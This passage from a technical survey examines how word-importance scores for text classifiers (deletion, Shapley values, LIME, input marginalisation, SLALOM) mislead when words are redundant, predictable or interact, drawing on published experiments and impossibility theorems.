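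Co-occurrence can also affect an interaction score through the method of filling gaps. Suppose that whenever only one of "Puerto" and "Rico" is missing, a second model guesses it correctly from the other. The additive classifier, which adds 2 for each word, then outputs 4 whether the text contains both words or only one. If it outputs 0 when both are missing, the interaction score is −4. A model in which either word is enough would give the same numbers, but here the redundancy comes from the texts and the gap-filling rather than the classifier.

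König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show that the two effects can cancel out. They define v as the share of an outcome's variation across a whole dataset that a set of features predicts. In one example, two independent features have effects that add up. In another, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and also interact. In both examples, each feature alone predicts half of the variation and the two together predict all of it, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. In the second example, this happens because the interaction adds as much to the joint prediction as the overlap from the correlation takes away. A result of 0 therefore doesn't rule out an interaction when v measures prediction across a dataset.

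### Words that interact but seldom co-occur

A classifier that compares instruments could answer "contradiction" for "harmonica" and "harp" even if no training pair had combined them. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested a similar case in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They made new hypotheses by changing one word or short phrase in premises from the standard inference data, for example replacing the saxophone a man is holding with an electric guitar. After human checks, they had 8,193 pairs, most of them contradictions.

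The ESIM network correctly classified 98.5% of the test pairs whose two swapped words had appeared together in at least 100 training contradictions, and 40.2% of those whose words had never appeared together in one. So co-occurrence in labelled examples helped a great deal but wasn't always necessary. But accuracy is only indirect evidence of interaction, because a network could also get the right answer from the new word alone.

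Words can also interact even when their meanings aren't obviously related. Dhamdhere and colleagues found an interaction between "A" and "crisp" in a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama". It accounted for 0.48 of the total change in the output, although "A" had almost no effect on its own. They think the model gave "crisp" extra weight because it came at the start of the review.

### Related words that a model ignores

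A reader can see that "fifth" and "16th" conflict. Glockner and colleagues found that a decomposable attention model, the type of classifier in the guitar example, got only 2.1% of such pairs right, or about 14 out of 663. It got 31.7% right for planets and 15.2% for countries. The researchers estimate human accuracy on the whole test at 94.1%. The relation that a reader sees rarely led this model to the right label, though low accuracy doesn't prove that the interaction was exactly zero.

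The model's accuracy fell from 46.2% when the clashing words had moderately similar embeddings to 20.2% when their embeddings were most similar. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, so the model may barely distinguish "fifth" from "16th". A close relation between two words can therefore make a model less likely to detect that they clash.

For musical instruments, the same model was right 96.9% of the time. This makes it more plausible that the classifier in the guitar example used the two instruments. However, the test had only 65 pairs, and the researchers had trained their own copy of the model.

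### What "correlated words" means in the group-mask paper

Chen and colleagues mostly seem to use "correlation" to mean interaction. They criticise single-word methods for ignoring "feature correlations" and discuss methods that detect "feature interactions" as the existing alternative. They also argue that the critical interactions in sentence pairs usually form between words from different sentences. But to show that their method works, they use examples in which the highlighted words are related in meaning, and they judge by eye that these words belong together.

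The paper's method doesn't measure any of the three kinds of correlation directly. It looks for groups of words that preserve the prediction when the model sees only one group, while spreading each sentence's words across the groups. Keeping two words together can help preserve the prediction even if they don't interact. In the model where each word adds 2, a group with both words gives 4 and a group with one gives 2, which favors keeping them together even though their interaction is 0. In the model where either word is enough, one word gives the same result as both, so nothing favors keeping them together even though their interaction is −4. The paper reports that "electric", "guitar" and "banjo" ended up in the two most important groups, so "guitar" and "banjo" may not have shared a group.

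The paper also concludes that BERT "tends to rely on word correlations", because deleting the words its method ranked highest lowered the predicted label's probability more than deleting those other methods ranked highest. An additive classifier could give the same result if one method ranked words better than the others.

A direct test of the "guitar" and "banjo" pair would compare the classifier's output for "contradiction" with both words present, with only "guitar", with only "banjo", and with neither. A clearly positive interaction would support the claim that the classifier used the two words together, as long as the result didn't depend on how the researchers replaced the missing words. Testing one suspected pair takes only four runs of the classifier, but testing every pair takes too long, so Chen and colleagues designed their method to avoid these calculations.

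## Words that repeat or predict one another

People who dislike a film often say so more than once. Suppose a review calls a film "terrible", "awful" and "slow", and a classifier's output for "negative" starts at 0. The output rises by 4 if the review contains "terrible", "awful" or both. "Slow" raises it by 3, so the output for the full review is 7. This example adds a third word to the model from the last section, in which either of two words is enough.

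| | terrible | awful | slow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on its own | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Deletion score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

As in that model, deleting either redundant word alone leaves the output unchanged, so each scores 0. This ranks the two harshest words in the review last, tied with "the", even though deleting both lowers the output by 4, more than deleting "slow" does.

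Shapley values again give the two words 2 each, which is less extreme but still puts "slow" first.

The more synonyms a reviewer uses to repeat a point, the lower each one ranks. When words are added one at a time, only the first of n such synonyms changes the output. Each synonym is first in 1/n of the orders, so it gets a score of 4/n, which is 1 when there are four. The equally weighted linear fit gives each of the four only 0.5, because a synonym changes the output only if the other three are missing, which happens in one of eight combinations. Suppose the review also contains "long", which adds 2, and "noisy", which adds 1.5. A display of the top three words would then show "slow", "long" and "noisy", but none of the four synonyms, which together contribute the most.

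A learned mask, by contrast, keeps "slow" and only one of "terrible" and "awful", because keeping both would increase the penalty on the number of words kept without helping to preserve the prediction. The synonym it keeps gets a full score and the other gets 0, which is misleading because the choice between them is arbitrary.

Because LIME's standard software removes every copy of a word at once, the scores depend on whether the reviewer repeats a word or uses a synonym. If the review contains "terrible" twice and the classifier counts it once, "terrible" scores about 4 and ranks first. If the review instead contains "terrible" and "awful", each scores about 2 and "slow" ranks first.

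Real classifiers tend to lose little accuracy when one word is deleted. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single tokens from the inputs of three classifiers. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on questions about passages, where the inputs averaged about 299 tokens. When they deleted about half the tokens, as LIME does, accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would texts in which most words carry little evidence.

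*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, though on time series rather than text. It gave a forecasting network two noisy copies of one signal, then measured how much the error grew without either copy and what share of that increase deletion scores and Shapley values each credited to the pair. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, deletion scores credited the pair with 50% of the increase and Shapley values with 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the results no longer distinguished the two methods.

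The two deletion scores added up to half rather than zero, probably because the network averaged the two copies. Removing one copy would then halve the signal in the forecast and raise the squared error by a quarter as much as removing both, so the two scores would add up to half. Deletion can miss the entire contribution of inputs that are exact substitutes for one another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this for teams of language-model agents in which every agent has an identical clone. When any one agent is removed, its clone can still do the work.

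### Whether splitting the credit is an error

The Shapley values in the table follow from the properties that make the method attractive. The scores must add up to 7. "Slow" always adds 3, so its score is 3. The other two words are interchangeable, so they must split the remaining 4 equally and get 2 each.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, argue that it is not an error for a Shapley value to credit a variable with information that other variables also carry. They think the right definition of importance depends on the decision. Someone who can take only one measurement needs to know how well each variable predicts on its own, while someone deciding whether to add another needs to know what it would add to the rest. Shapley values suit cases where several correlated measurements capture the same thing and the credit must be divided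 among them. Their study measures importance across a whole population in simulated tables of numbers, but the three rows of the table above differ in the same way.

Splitting credit is also reasonable when the aim is to reward contributors. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer. It scores each key point in the answer by its best supporting source alone, so sources that support the same point overlap, as "terrible" and "awful" do. The weaker source gets a smaller share. Similarly, if "terrible" alone adds 4, "bad" alone adds 2 and both together add 4, their Shapley values are 3 and 1.

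The values become misleading when someone uses them to rank the words. A reader who sees "slow" at the top will probably conclude that pace mattered most to the classifier, when the reviewer's general verdict mattered more. The ranking doesn't show that "terrible" and "awful" make the same contribution. If the display omits the numbers or the lower words, the reader can't add up the pair's weight.

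Even when all the scores are available, adding them up works only in simple cases. It works for "terrible" and "awful" because neither interacts with "slow". Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiment but scored each signal's whole history as one unit instead of each time point separately. The pair's Shapley values then added up to about three and a half times its joint value. Their explanation is that only the total of all the Shapley values is fixed, and any group's share of it depends on how the input is divided into units. They add that removing a signal's whole history produces very unrealistic inputs.

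So the defence justifies the values but not the ranking. Scoring "terrible" and "awful" as one block would give the block a score of 4 and rank it first, but someone would have to choose which words to group.

### Scores that discount repetition

Some recent methods are designed to give repeated evidence less credit. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the same contributions as a Shapley value but takes the smallest one instead of the average. It is meant for selecting variables in statistical models, where a redundant variable can be dropped.

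In an example that illustrates the method, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. Yet the Shapley values are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. The method uses the minimum instead, which gives 0, 0 and 1 and so correctly keeps only X₃.

For the film review, the minimum gives "terrible" and "awful" scores of 0 and "slow" a score of 3, the same as deletion. The zeros are correct for each word separately, since the classifier can do without either one, but dropping both would lower the output from 7 to 3. Zheng and Raskutti say their rule finds the smallest sufficient set only under standard assumptions that make this set unique. Here it isn't unique, because "terrible" with "slow" and "awful" with "slow" both give 7.

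Their main theorem also assumes that if a variable adds nothing to a set of variables, it will still add nothing when the set grows. This assumption often fails for language. For example, "not" may have no effect on its own but still reverse the effect of "good".

A second method, RISE, has been tried on blocks of text rather than single words. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, use it to score the instructions, retrieved passages and questions in a language model's input. Such inputs often repeat information. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that in one dataset of questions about illustrated documents, 102 of 196 questions had a fact supported by at least two of the 15 candidate pieces of evidence.

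RISE measures how much information a block gives about the model's output once all the other blocks are known, then divides this by the total for all blocks. The paper motivates this with the example of a person who asks three people the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats A's advice, and C says to turn right. The person turns left. According to the paper, a good explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost no credit, because B added no new information.

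The formula doesn't do this. Once B's advice is known, A's adds nothing either, and the paper proves that two exact duplicates both get 0. The paper also claims that adding a redundant block leaves the original blocks' scores unchanged, but that can't be true when a block with a positive score gains an exact copy, because its score would fall to 0.

The experiments don't distinguish RISE from ordinary deletion either. In 30 tests with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, RISE and leaving out one block at a time had identical averages and spreads on both reported measures. On 20 question-answering examples with repeated or reworded text, RISE split credit among duplicates less than a perturbation method did, with an index of 0.50 against 0.73. Attention weights did better than both, at 0.29.

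MinShap and RISE can both help someone decide what to cut from an input, provided they cut one item at a time and rescore the rest after each cut. Neither method shows that "terrible" and "awful" were the main evidence for the label.

### Words that their neighbours give away

A word can also score low because the rest of the text makes it easy to guess. This happens when deletion scores use another model's suggestions to fill the gap. In the version that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, input marginalisation, the language model BERT makes the suggestions, and each one counts according to p(w), the probability that BERT gives it:

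score of word i = log odds of f(text) − log odds of [sum over words w of p(w) × f(text with w in the gap)]

The original word is usually among the suggestions, and it may have nearly all of the probability. One film review in *Double Trouble* contains the phrase "a good stepping stone", and BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 with "stepping" and 0.05 with any other word. The average output, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is 0.979 × 0.95 + 0.021 × 0.05, or about 0.93. This is only 0.02 below the original output, although any other word would lower the output by 0.90.

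Pham and colleagues argue that this makes the method unfaithful by design, because a predictable word gets a score near zero however much the classifier depends on it. They tested the method on BERT-based classifiers for film reviews, sentence pairs and questions about passages. BERT's top prediction for the missing word was correct 49%, 59% and 65% of the time, respectively. When the prediction was correct, its average probability was 0.81 to 0.86.

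In one of their sentence pairs, people are preparing hot air balloons for takeoff in the premise and cars for racing in the hypothesis. The pair is labeled "contradiction". The words "hot", "air" and "balloons" have probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, and all three get importance scores near zero, although human annotators marked words such as "hot" and "air" as important.

Saying the score is "always near zero" is slightly too strong, because the method measures differences in log odds. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the classifier's output can fall by at most 0.19, but a small fall in output can be a large fall in log odds. For example, if a classifier outputs 0.999 and BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98, the log odds can fall from 6.9 to 3.8. The argument is strongest for words like "hot", which BERT predicts with a probability of 0.9997, so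 the same classifier's log odds can fall by only about 0.3.

The researchers also tested whether the scores changed with the classifier, as they should if they describe it. They replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, left the earlier layers unchanged, and scored the words again. For film reviews, 62% of the words' scores changed sign under input marginalisation, compared with 71% under plain deletion. For sentence pairs, the figures were 50% and 56%. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three rounds of randomisation. The input marginalisation scores therefore did change with the classifier, though less than the deletion scores did.

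Kim and colleagues reported that their method, input marginalisation, beat simpler ones. Pham and colleagues attribute this result to the test, which removed the top-ranked words by replacing them with BERT's suggestions. Input marginalisation computes its scores the same way, and it came first among the BERT-based methods on that test. When the test deleted the words instead, input marginalisation came last and plain deletion came first.

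To avoid this bias, they deleted the top-ranked words from the film reviews and trained new classifiers on the remaining text. Deleting the words that a better method ranks highest should remove more of the evidence and leave the new classifier less accurate. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% using deletion scores and 76.2% using input marginalisation, the only statistically significant difference in six comparisons. Deletion scores also agreed better overall with human highlights. The results therefore give no reason to prefer input marginalisation, but they don't show that deletion is much better.

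BERT's suggestions helped more when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used them to fill the gaps in LIME's shortened texts and repeated the retraining test. With 30% of words deleted, accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME, so filling the gaps had identified more of the useful words. The suggestions may have helped more here because LIME removes about half the words, often including the neighbours that would reveal a missing word. Filling the gaps didn't improve agreement with human highlights.

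All of this concerns classifiers from 2021, and later work questions the retraining test as well. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that redundancy can make the test underestimate faithfulness. If an explanation correctly highlights "terrible" and the test deletes it, a new classifier can learn to rely on "awful" and stay accurate. The new classifier is also a different model from the one the explanation described.

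*ReAGent* (2024), a method for models that generate text, also replaces groups of tokens with predictions from a language model, in this case RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Using random words instead, or random words of the same part of speech, didn't make its scores consistently more faithful and often took thousands of steps. Like the filled version of LIME, ReAGent replaces several tokens at once, so its results don't support replacing predictable words one at a time.

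The problem of matching tests also appears outside text. In time-series experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Shapley rankings beat deletion rankings in 26 of 27 runs when the test replaced removed values with their averages. When the test instead estimated the removed values from the remaining ones, Shapley rankings beat deletion rankings in only 11 runs.

### Filling gaps independently or from the remaining words

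Input marginalisation fills a gap with words that fit the rest of the text, which is called conditional (or observational) replacement. Interventional (or marginal) replacement draws words regardless of the rest of the text. The choice also affects Shapley values, where conditional replacement can credit a word that the classifier never uses.

In an example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "Puerto" and 0 otherwise, ignoring "Rico". Half the texts in a collection contain "Puerto", half contain "Rico", and 90% of those with "Rico" also contain "Puerto". The text to explain contains both words.

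With independent replacement, the expected output is 0.5 whenever "Puerto" is unknown, whether or not "Rico" is known. With conditional replacement, knowing "Rico" raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because "Puerto" is then probably present too. "Rico" therefore adds 0.4 if it is added before "Puerto" and nothing if it is added after, for an average of 0.2.

| Replacement | Score | Puerto (used) | Rico (ignored) |
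|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Deletion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Independent | Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | Deletion | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | Shapley | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Conditional replacement gives "Puerto" a deletion score of only 0.1, even though that is the only word the classifier uses. The same problem occurred with "hot air balloons". The Shapley version gives "Puerto" a higher score, but it also assigns some of the credit to "Rico".

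Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in health records (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model uses, while independent replacement gave it 0.

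Researchers disagree about whether such credit is a fault, and Sarpong and Commey summarise the two sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional replacement confuses association with causation, and they recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent replacement tests the model on combinations that never occur, which can greatly inflate the scores of highly correlated features. In text, it might produce "Puerto violin", and nobody knows whether a classifier's output for such a phrase reflects how it treats ordinary sentences.

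Crediting an unused feature can also be useful. A lender may remove a protected characteristic from its model but still rely on a proxy for it, such as neighbourhood. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes how conditional replacement can reveal this indirect influence. It also concludes that both methods have serious drawbacks, since conditional replacement needs a second model of how the features are related and independent replacement produces unrealistic inputs.

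Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose choosing how to assign credit based on the explanation's purpose. A rejected loan applicant would want an explanation that is "true to the model", crediting only the features the model uses. A biologist looking for relevant genes would want one that is "true to the data", sharing credit among all the features that carry the information. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) draws the same distinction.

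They tested both cases. For loans, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly the change in the output when that feature is set to its average. For genes, they used real measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40. This test is more informative because the right answer didn't come from either scoring method.

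Neither experiment used text, where the choice is harder. Someone who asks why a classifier chose the label "contradiction" usually wants to know which words that classifier used, which is a reason to prefer independent replacement. But independent replacement can scramble sentences, and neural text classifiers can behave unpredictably on scrambled sentences. Conditional replacement keeps the sentences natural, but it mixes the language model's predictions into every score, so "hot" may get a low score only because "air balloons" made it predictable.

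## Words that matter only in combination

"Not" and "bad" have an effect together that neither has alone, unlike "terrible" and "awful", which can replace each other. Suppose a classifier outputs 0 for a text with neither "not" nor "bad", −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and 2 for "not bad". Outputs above 0 mean "positive" and outputs below 0 mean "negative". Each word lowers the output on its own, but together they raise it, and their interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = +6.

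"Not" lowers the output by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 5, from −3 to 2, when it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, 2. "Bad" lowers the output by 3 when it is added first and raises it by 3 when it is added second, so the effects cancel out and its Shapley value is 0. A coloured display would show "not" as the reason for the positive label and leave "bad" uncoloured, like "the", which scores 0 because it never has any effect.

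Someone who reads the scores as amounts to add or subtract would predict these outputs:

| Words kept | Actual output | From Shapley values (2, 0) | From linear fit (2, 0) | From deletion scores (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −6 |
| not | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| bad | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The Shapley values always give the right output for the empty text and the full text, but here they are wrong by 3 for each word alone. Removing "bad" flips the label to negative, though a reader would expect from these values that the text would stay positive. The most negative of the four texts is "bad" alone, which the reader would expect to be neutral.

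The equally weighted linear fit has the same two scores and a constant of −1.5. It is off by 1.5 on every text, so its squared errors add up to 9, while the squared differences between the outputs and their average add up to 13. The fit therefore explains 4/13 of the variation, or 31%, and no additive formula does better on these four texts.

Deletion scores correctly predict the effect of removing either word alone, because that is what they measure. When both words are missing, the scores predict −6 instead of 0. The scores also make "bad" look like strong evidence that a review is positive, which is true only next to "not".

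Real classifiers produce similar scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, and masking "never" turns the classifier's output negative. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows a LIME explanation in which "not" has a positive score. The score is accurate near the sentence it explains, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to the paper's second example sentence, where "not" has no positive influence.

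### Why a transformer can't simply add up its words

The numbers for "not bad" are invented, and a real classifier might in principle be additive. In their proof that simple transformers can't be, apart from trivial exceptions, Leemann and colleagues use texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect perfect perfect". For a network with one layer and a text with k copies of the word, it goes like this:

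1. Every copy enters the network as the same embedding. From it, the network computes the same value vector v for each copy, which is the information that the copy passes on.
2. The network also computes a raw attention score for each copy. The copies are identical, so these scores all equal the same number s. A function called softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1, so each copy gets exp(s) / (k × exp(s)) = 1/k.
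3. The attention output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, k × (1/k) × v = v. It is the same for any number of copies.
4. The rest of the network receives only this attention output and the embedding of one token, which is the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2. Here that token is always "perfect". Both inputs are the same for every k, so the final output is too.
5. An additive model with a weight of 1.5 for "perfect" and a constant of 0 must output 1.5 for one copy, 3 for two and 4.5 for three.

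Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other unless the weight is 0. If a word's weight can depend on its position, only the weight at the first position can be nonzero, because every further copy must still add nothing. The exceptions are therefore models whose output never changes and models whose output depends only on the first token. Using probabilities instead of log odds doesn't change this, because an output that is constant on one scale is constant on the other.

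In such a network, copies of the same word are redundant, just as "terrible" and "awful" are, so each copy's Shapley value shrinks as the number of copies grows. Leemann and colleagues saw this pattern in networks they trained on data where each "perfect" should count for 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the estimated Shapley values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

The proof assumes the network has no position embeddings, the numbers most transformers use to mark each token's place in the text. It also requires the additive formula to hold for texts of every length up to the maximum, including texts made up of one repeated word. The researchers extend the proof to several layers. If all copies are identical when they enter a layer, they are also identical when they leave it, however many there are, so the argument applies again at the next layer.

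For position embeddings, the researchers offer an argument rather than a proof. A network could use positions to tell two copies of a word from three, but to be additive it would have to undo the averaging for every possible text. They argue that there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size to do this. The number of texts alone doesn't establish that, because an additive model has only one number per word and still gives the right output for all of them.

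The proof has a similar gap for BERT, which puts a special marker at the start of every text. The proof treats the marker as an ordinary word. But if the marker and k copies of "perfect" all get equal attention, the marker's weight is 1/(k + 1), which depends on k. Later parts of the network could in principle use this weight to compute the number of copies.

The evidence that real classifiers aren't additive therefore comes mainly from experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated artificial reviews from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "the". They drew each label at random, with log odds equal to the sum of the weights, so an additive model was exactly right for the data. They then trained unmodified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The true log odds rise by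 1.5 with each copy, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers didn't change this. Simpler networks without attention followed the rise fairly well.

A four-layer BERT network gave 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −2.6 for "worst". Adding a second "perfect" did not change the output, so any additive formula that fits these outputs, even one with different weights for each position, would give −2.6 for "worst perfect". The network gave 0.0, about halfway between its outputs for the two words.

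These tests use unusual texts, since only one word in twenty in the training data was "perfect" and long runs of it would almost never have occurred. The researchers also fitted a linear formula to the networks' outputs on 10,000 ordinary mixed texts. For BERT with two layers, the formula's average squared error was 0.28. The correct log odds in this data have a variance of about 5.6, and if the network's outputs varied by a similar amount, the formula captured most of that variation. A transformer can be close to additive on ordinary texts even if it fails completely on "perfect perfect perfect".

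### A value and an importance for each word

Since attention takes averages, Leemann and colleagues propose to describe a transformer by a weighted average instead of a sum. Their formula, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), gives each word two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

output = sum of αᵢ × vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [sum of exp(sⱼ) over all words in the text]

A word's value is the classifier's output when the text contains only that word. Its importance determines how much that value counts when there are other words. In one film review, "the" has a positive value but very low importance, so the classifier would label a text containing only "the" as positive, but the word has little effect when there are others.

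The formula handles repetition easily. With a value of 2.5 for "perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and equal importance for both, it gives 2.5 for any number of "perfect"s and −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to what the four-layer network gave. On the ordinary artificial texts, it fitted all twelve transformers better than the linear formula. For the two-layer BERT, its average squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.28 for the linear formula. The gain was sometimes small. For a one-layer GPT-2, the error fell only from 0.20 to 0.17.

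Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict how the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, a form of relevance propagation. LIME and Shapley values had errors similar to those of relevance propagation, and the researchers suggest that these three methods may be as accurate as a linear formula can be.

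The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the second number, though. The researchers fitted this version of SLALOM to copies of the text with at most five tokens missing, which closely resemble the test, whereas standard LIME uses copies with about half the words missing. Some of SLALOM's advantage may come from this choice of copies. Fitting a linear formula to the same lightly shortened texts would show how much.

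Better predictions of the output also didn't always come with a better ranking of the words. In another test, the researchers deleted the top-ranked tokens first and scored each method by how far the output fell. On film reviews, this version of SLALOM and Shapley values both scored about 0.87. On restaurant reviews, Shapley values scored 0.85, this version of SLALOM scored 0.69, and a second version, fitted to two-token texts, scored 0.80.

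SLALOM can't describe "not bad". If the value of "not" is −1 and the value of "bad" is −3, their weighted average lies between −3 and −1 whatever their importance, but the classifier outputs 2. Averaging lets one word outweigh another but can't produce a positive score from two negative values. The researchers acknowledge that SLALOM scores single tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. They also recommend it only for models known to have attention-like behaviour.

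### Approximating the classifier near one text

One objection is that a word-score explanation concerns a single text, so its additive formula only has to be accurate for that text and slightly altered versions of it, not for every possible text. LIME explicitly takes this approach.

The theorem doesn't rule this out. It excludes an exact match across all texts, and its proof relies on texts that repeat a single word. It sets no minimum error for shortened versions of an ordinary review, so a transformer could be almost additive across them. Even for "not bad", the deletion scores are exactly right when only one word is missing.

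The accuracy of deletion scores depends on how much of the text changes. When two words are missing, the scores can be wrong by the interaction between them. When ten are missing, there are 45 pairs whose interactions can cause errors. The errors stay small if most of these interactions are near zero.

Kang and colleagues tested this with much larger changes. They masked random parts of each input 10,000 times and calculated how much of the variation in the output each explanation reproduced. This is the same measure that comes to 31% for "not bad". It counts every possible mask equally, so a typical mask hides about half the text. On long inputs, their method, which also scores interactions, improved on single-word methods by up to about 20%, so single-word scores still captured most of what the richer explanation did.

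A good average fit can hide a large error on the words that matter most. Removing "not" from a 200-word review changes 0.5% of the text and may reverse its verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that LIME's formula can fit badly even on texts close to the one being explained, and in *Anchors* they add that its scores don't show which other texts the explanation applies to. As an alternative, they propose rules with a stated scope, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the label is positive".

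The objection is correct that the theorem doesn't discredit every word score, but it is a weaker defense of how people use the scores. After seeing a highlight, it is natural to ask "Would this still be positive without 'not' and 'bad'?" or "What will the classifier do with 'not' in the next review?" Deletion scores aren't guaranteed to be right for either question.

### Impossibility theorems

A further problem with Shapley values and integrated gradients is that they depend partly on how the model behaves at a baseline, which may be far from the text in question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what a user can infer from such scores about the model's behaviour near the input. The user sees one feature's score and wants to know how the output would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same.

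Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- The scores are complete: they add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
- The scores are linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the features can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any function from a fairly rich class. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, because they can represent functions made of straight pieces.

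A model with one feature shows how the proof works. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Suppose one model rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input and keeps rising. Another also starts at 0, rises to 3 at 0.8 and then falls, passing through 2 at the input. Both give the feature a score of 2, but a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the class of models includes one for every combination of score and behaviour near the input.

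It follows that no rule based only on the score can reliably distinguish two kinds of local behaviour. If a rule identifies every falling model with a probability of at least 90%, there is a rising model with the same score that the rule also calls "falling" at least 90% of the time. In the worst case, this is no better than guessing without looking at the score. Without further assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out several common inferences:

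- A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output.
- A score of 0 doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.
- Different scores don't imply that two models behave differently near the input.

People do rely on such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

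The theorem shows only that scores can fail in the worst case, but the researchers also found failures in less contrived settings. They proved that for a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

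Gradients do better for very small changes because they measure the slope at the input. The researchers prove that, for small enough changes, a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. This guarantee is of little use for text, because changing an embedding very slightly doesn't turn "bad" into another word, and replacing or deleting the word is a large change.

None of the experiments used text, and the theorem doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend it to features with discrete values, but only if each feature can take more than a few, and a word in a removal test has only two. If a classifier depended on only one such word, a complete and linear score would be exactly the effect of removing it. When words interact, the scores can lead to the same false inferences as in the theorem, even in a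 two-word text. "Bad" has a Shapley value of 0, but removing it from "not bad" lowers the output by 3. "Not" has a Shapley value of 2, but adding it to an empty text lowers the output by 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. They prove that gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that Shapley values and anchors are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. Since anchors are rules like the one for "not bad", switching from scores to rules doesn't avoid the problem by itself. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, so their result is an argument for stating what one assumes about the model.

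Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In one of their examples, the question is whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Even if the output can't change too abruptly, a test that detects a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs. Questions about particular words often need far fewer, since deleting one word takes one extra run and testing a suspected pair takes four in all.

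## Irrelevant words at the top of the ranking

A highlighted word can be irrelevant in several senses. It may be unrelated to the label, appearing equally often in texts with every label. The classifier may not use it, so removing it would leave the output unchanged. Or it may look unconvincing to a reader. A word can be irrelevant in one sense but not another. For example, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions in the inference data, so a classifier may well use it, but few readers would accept that word alone as a reason why two sentences conflict.

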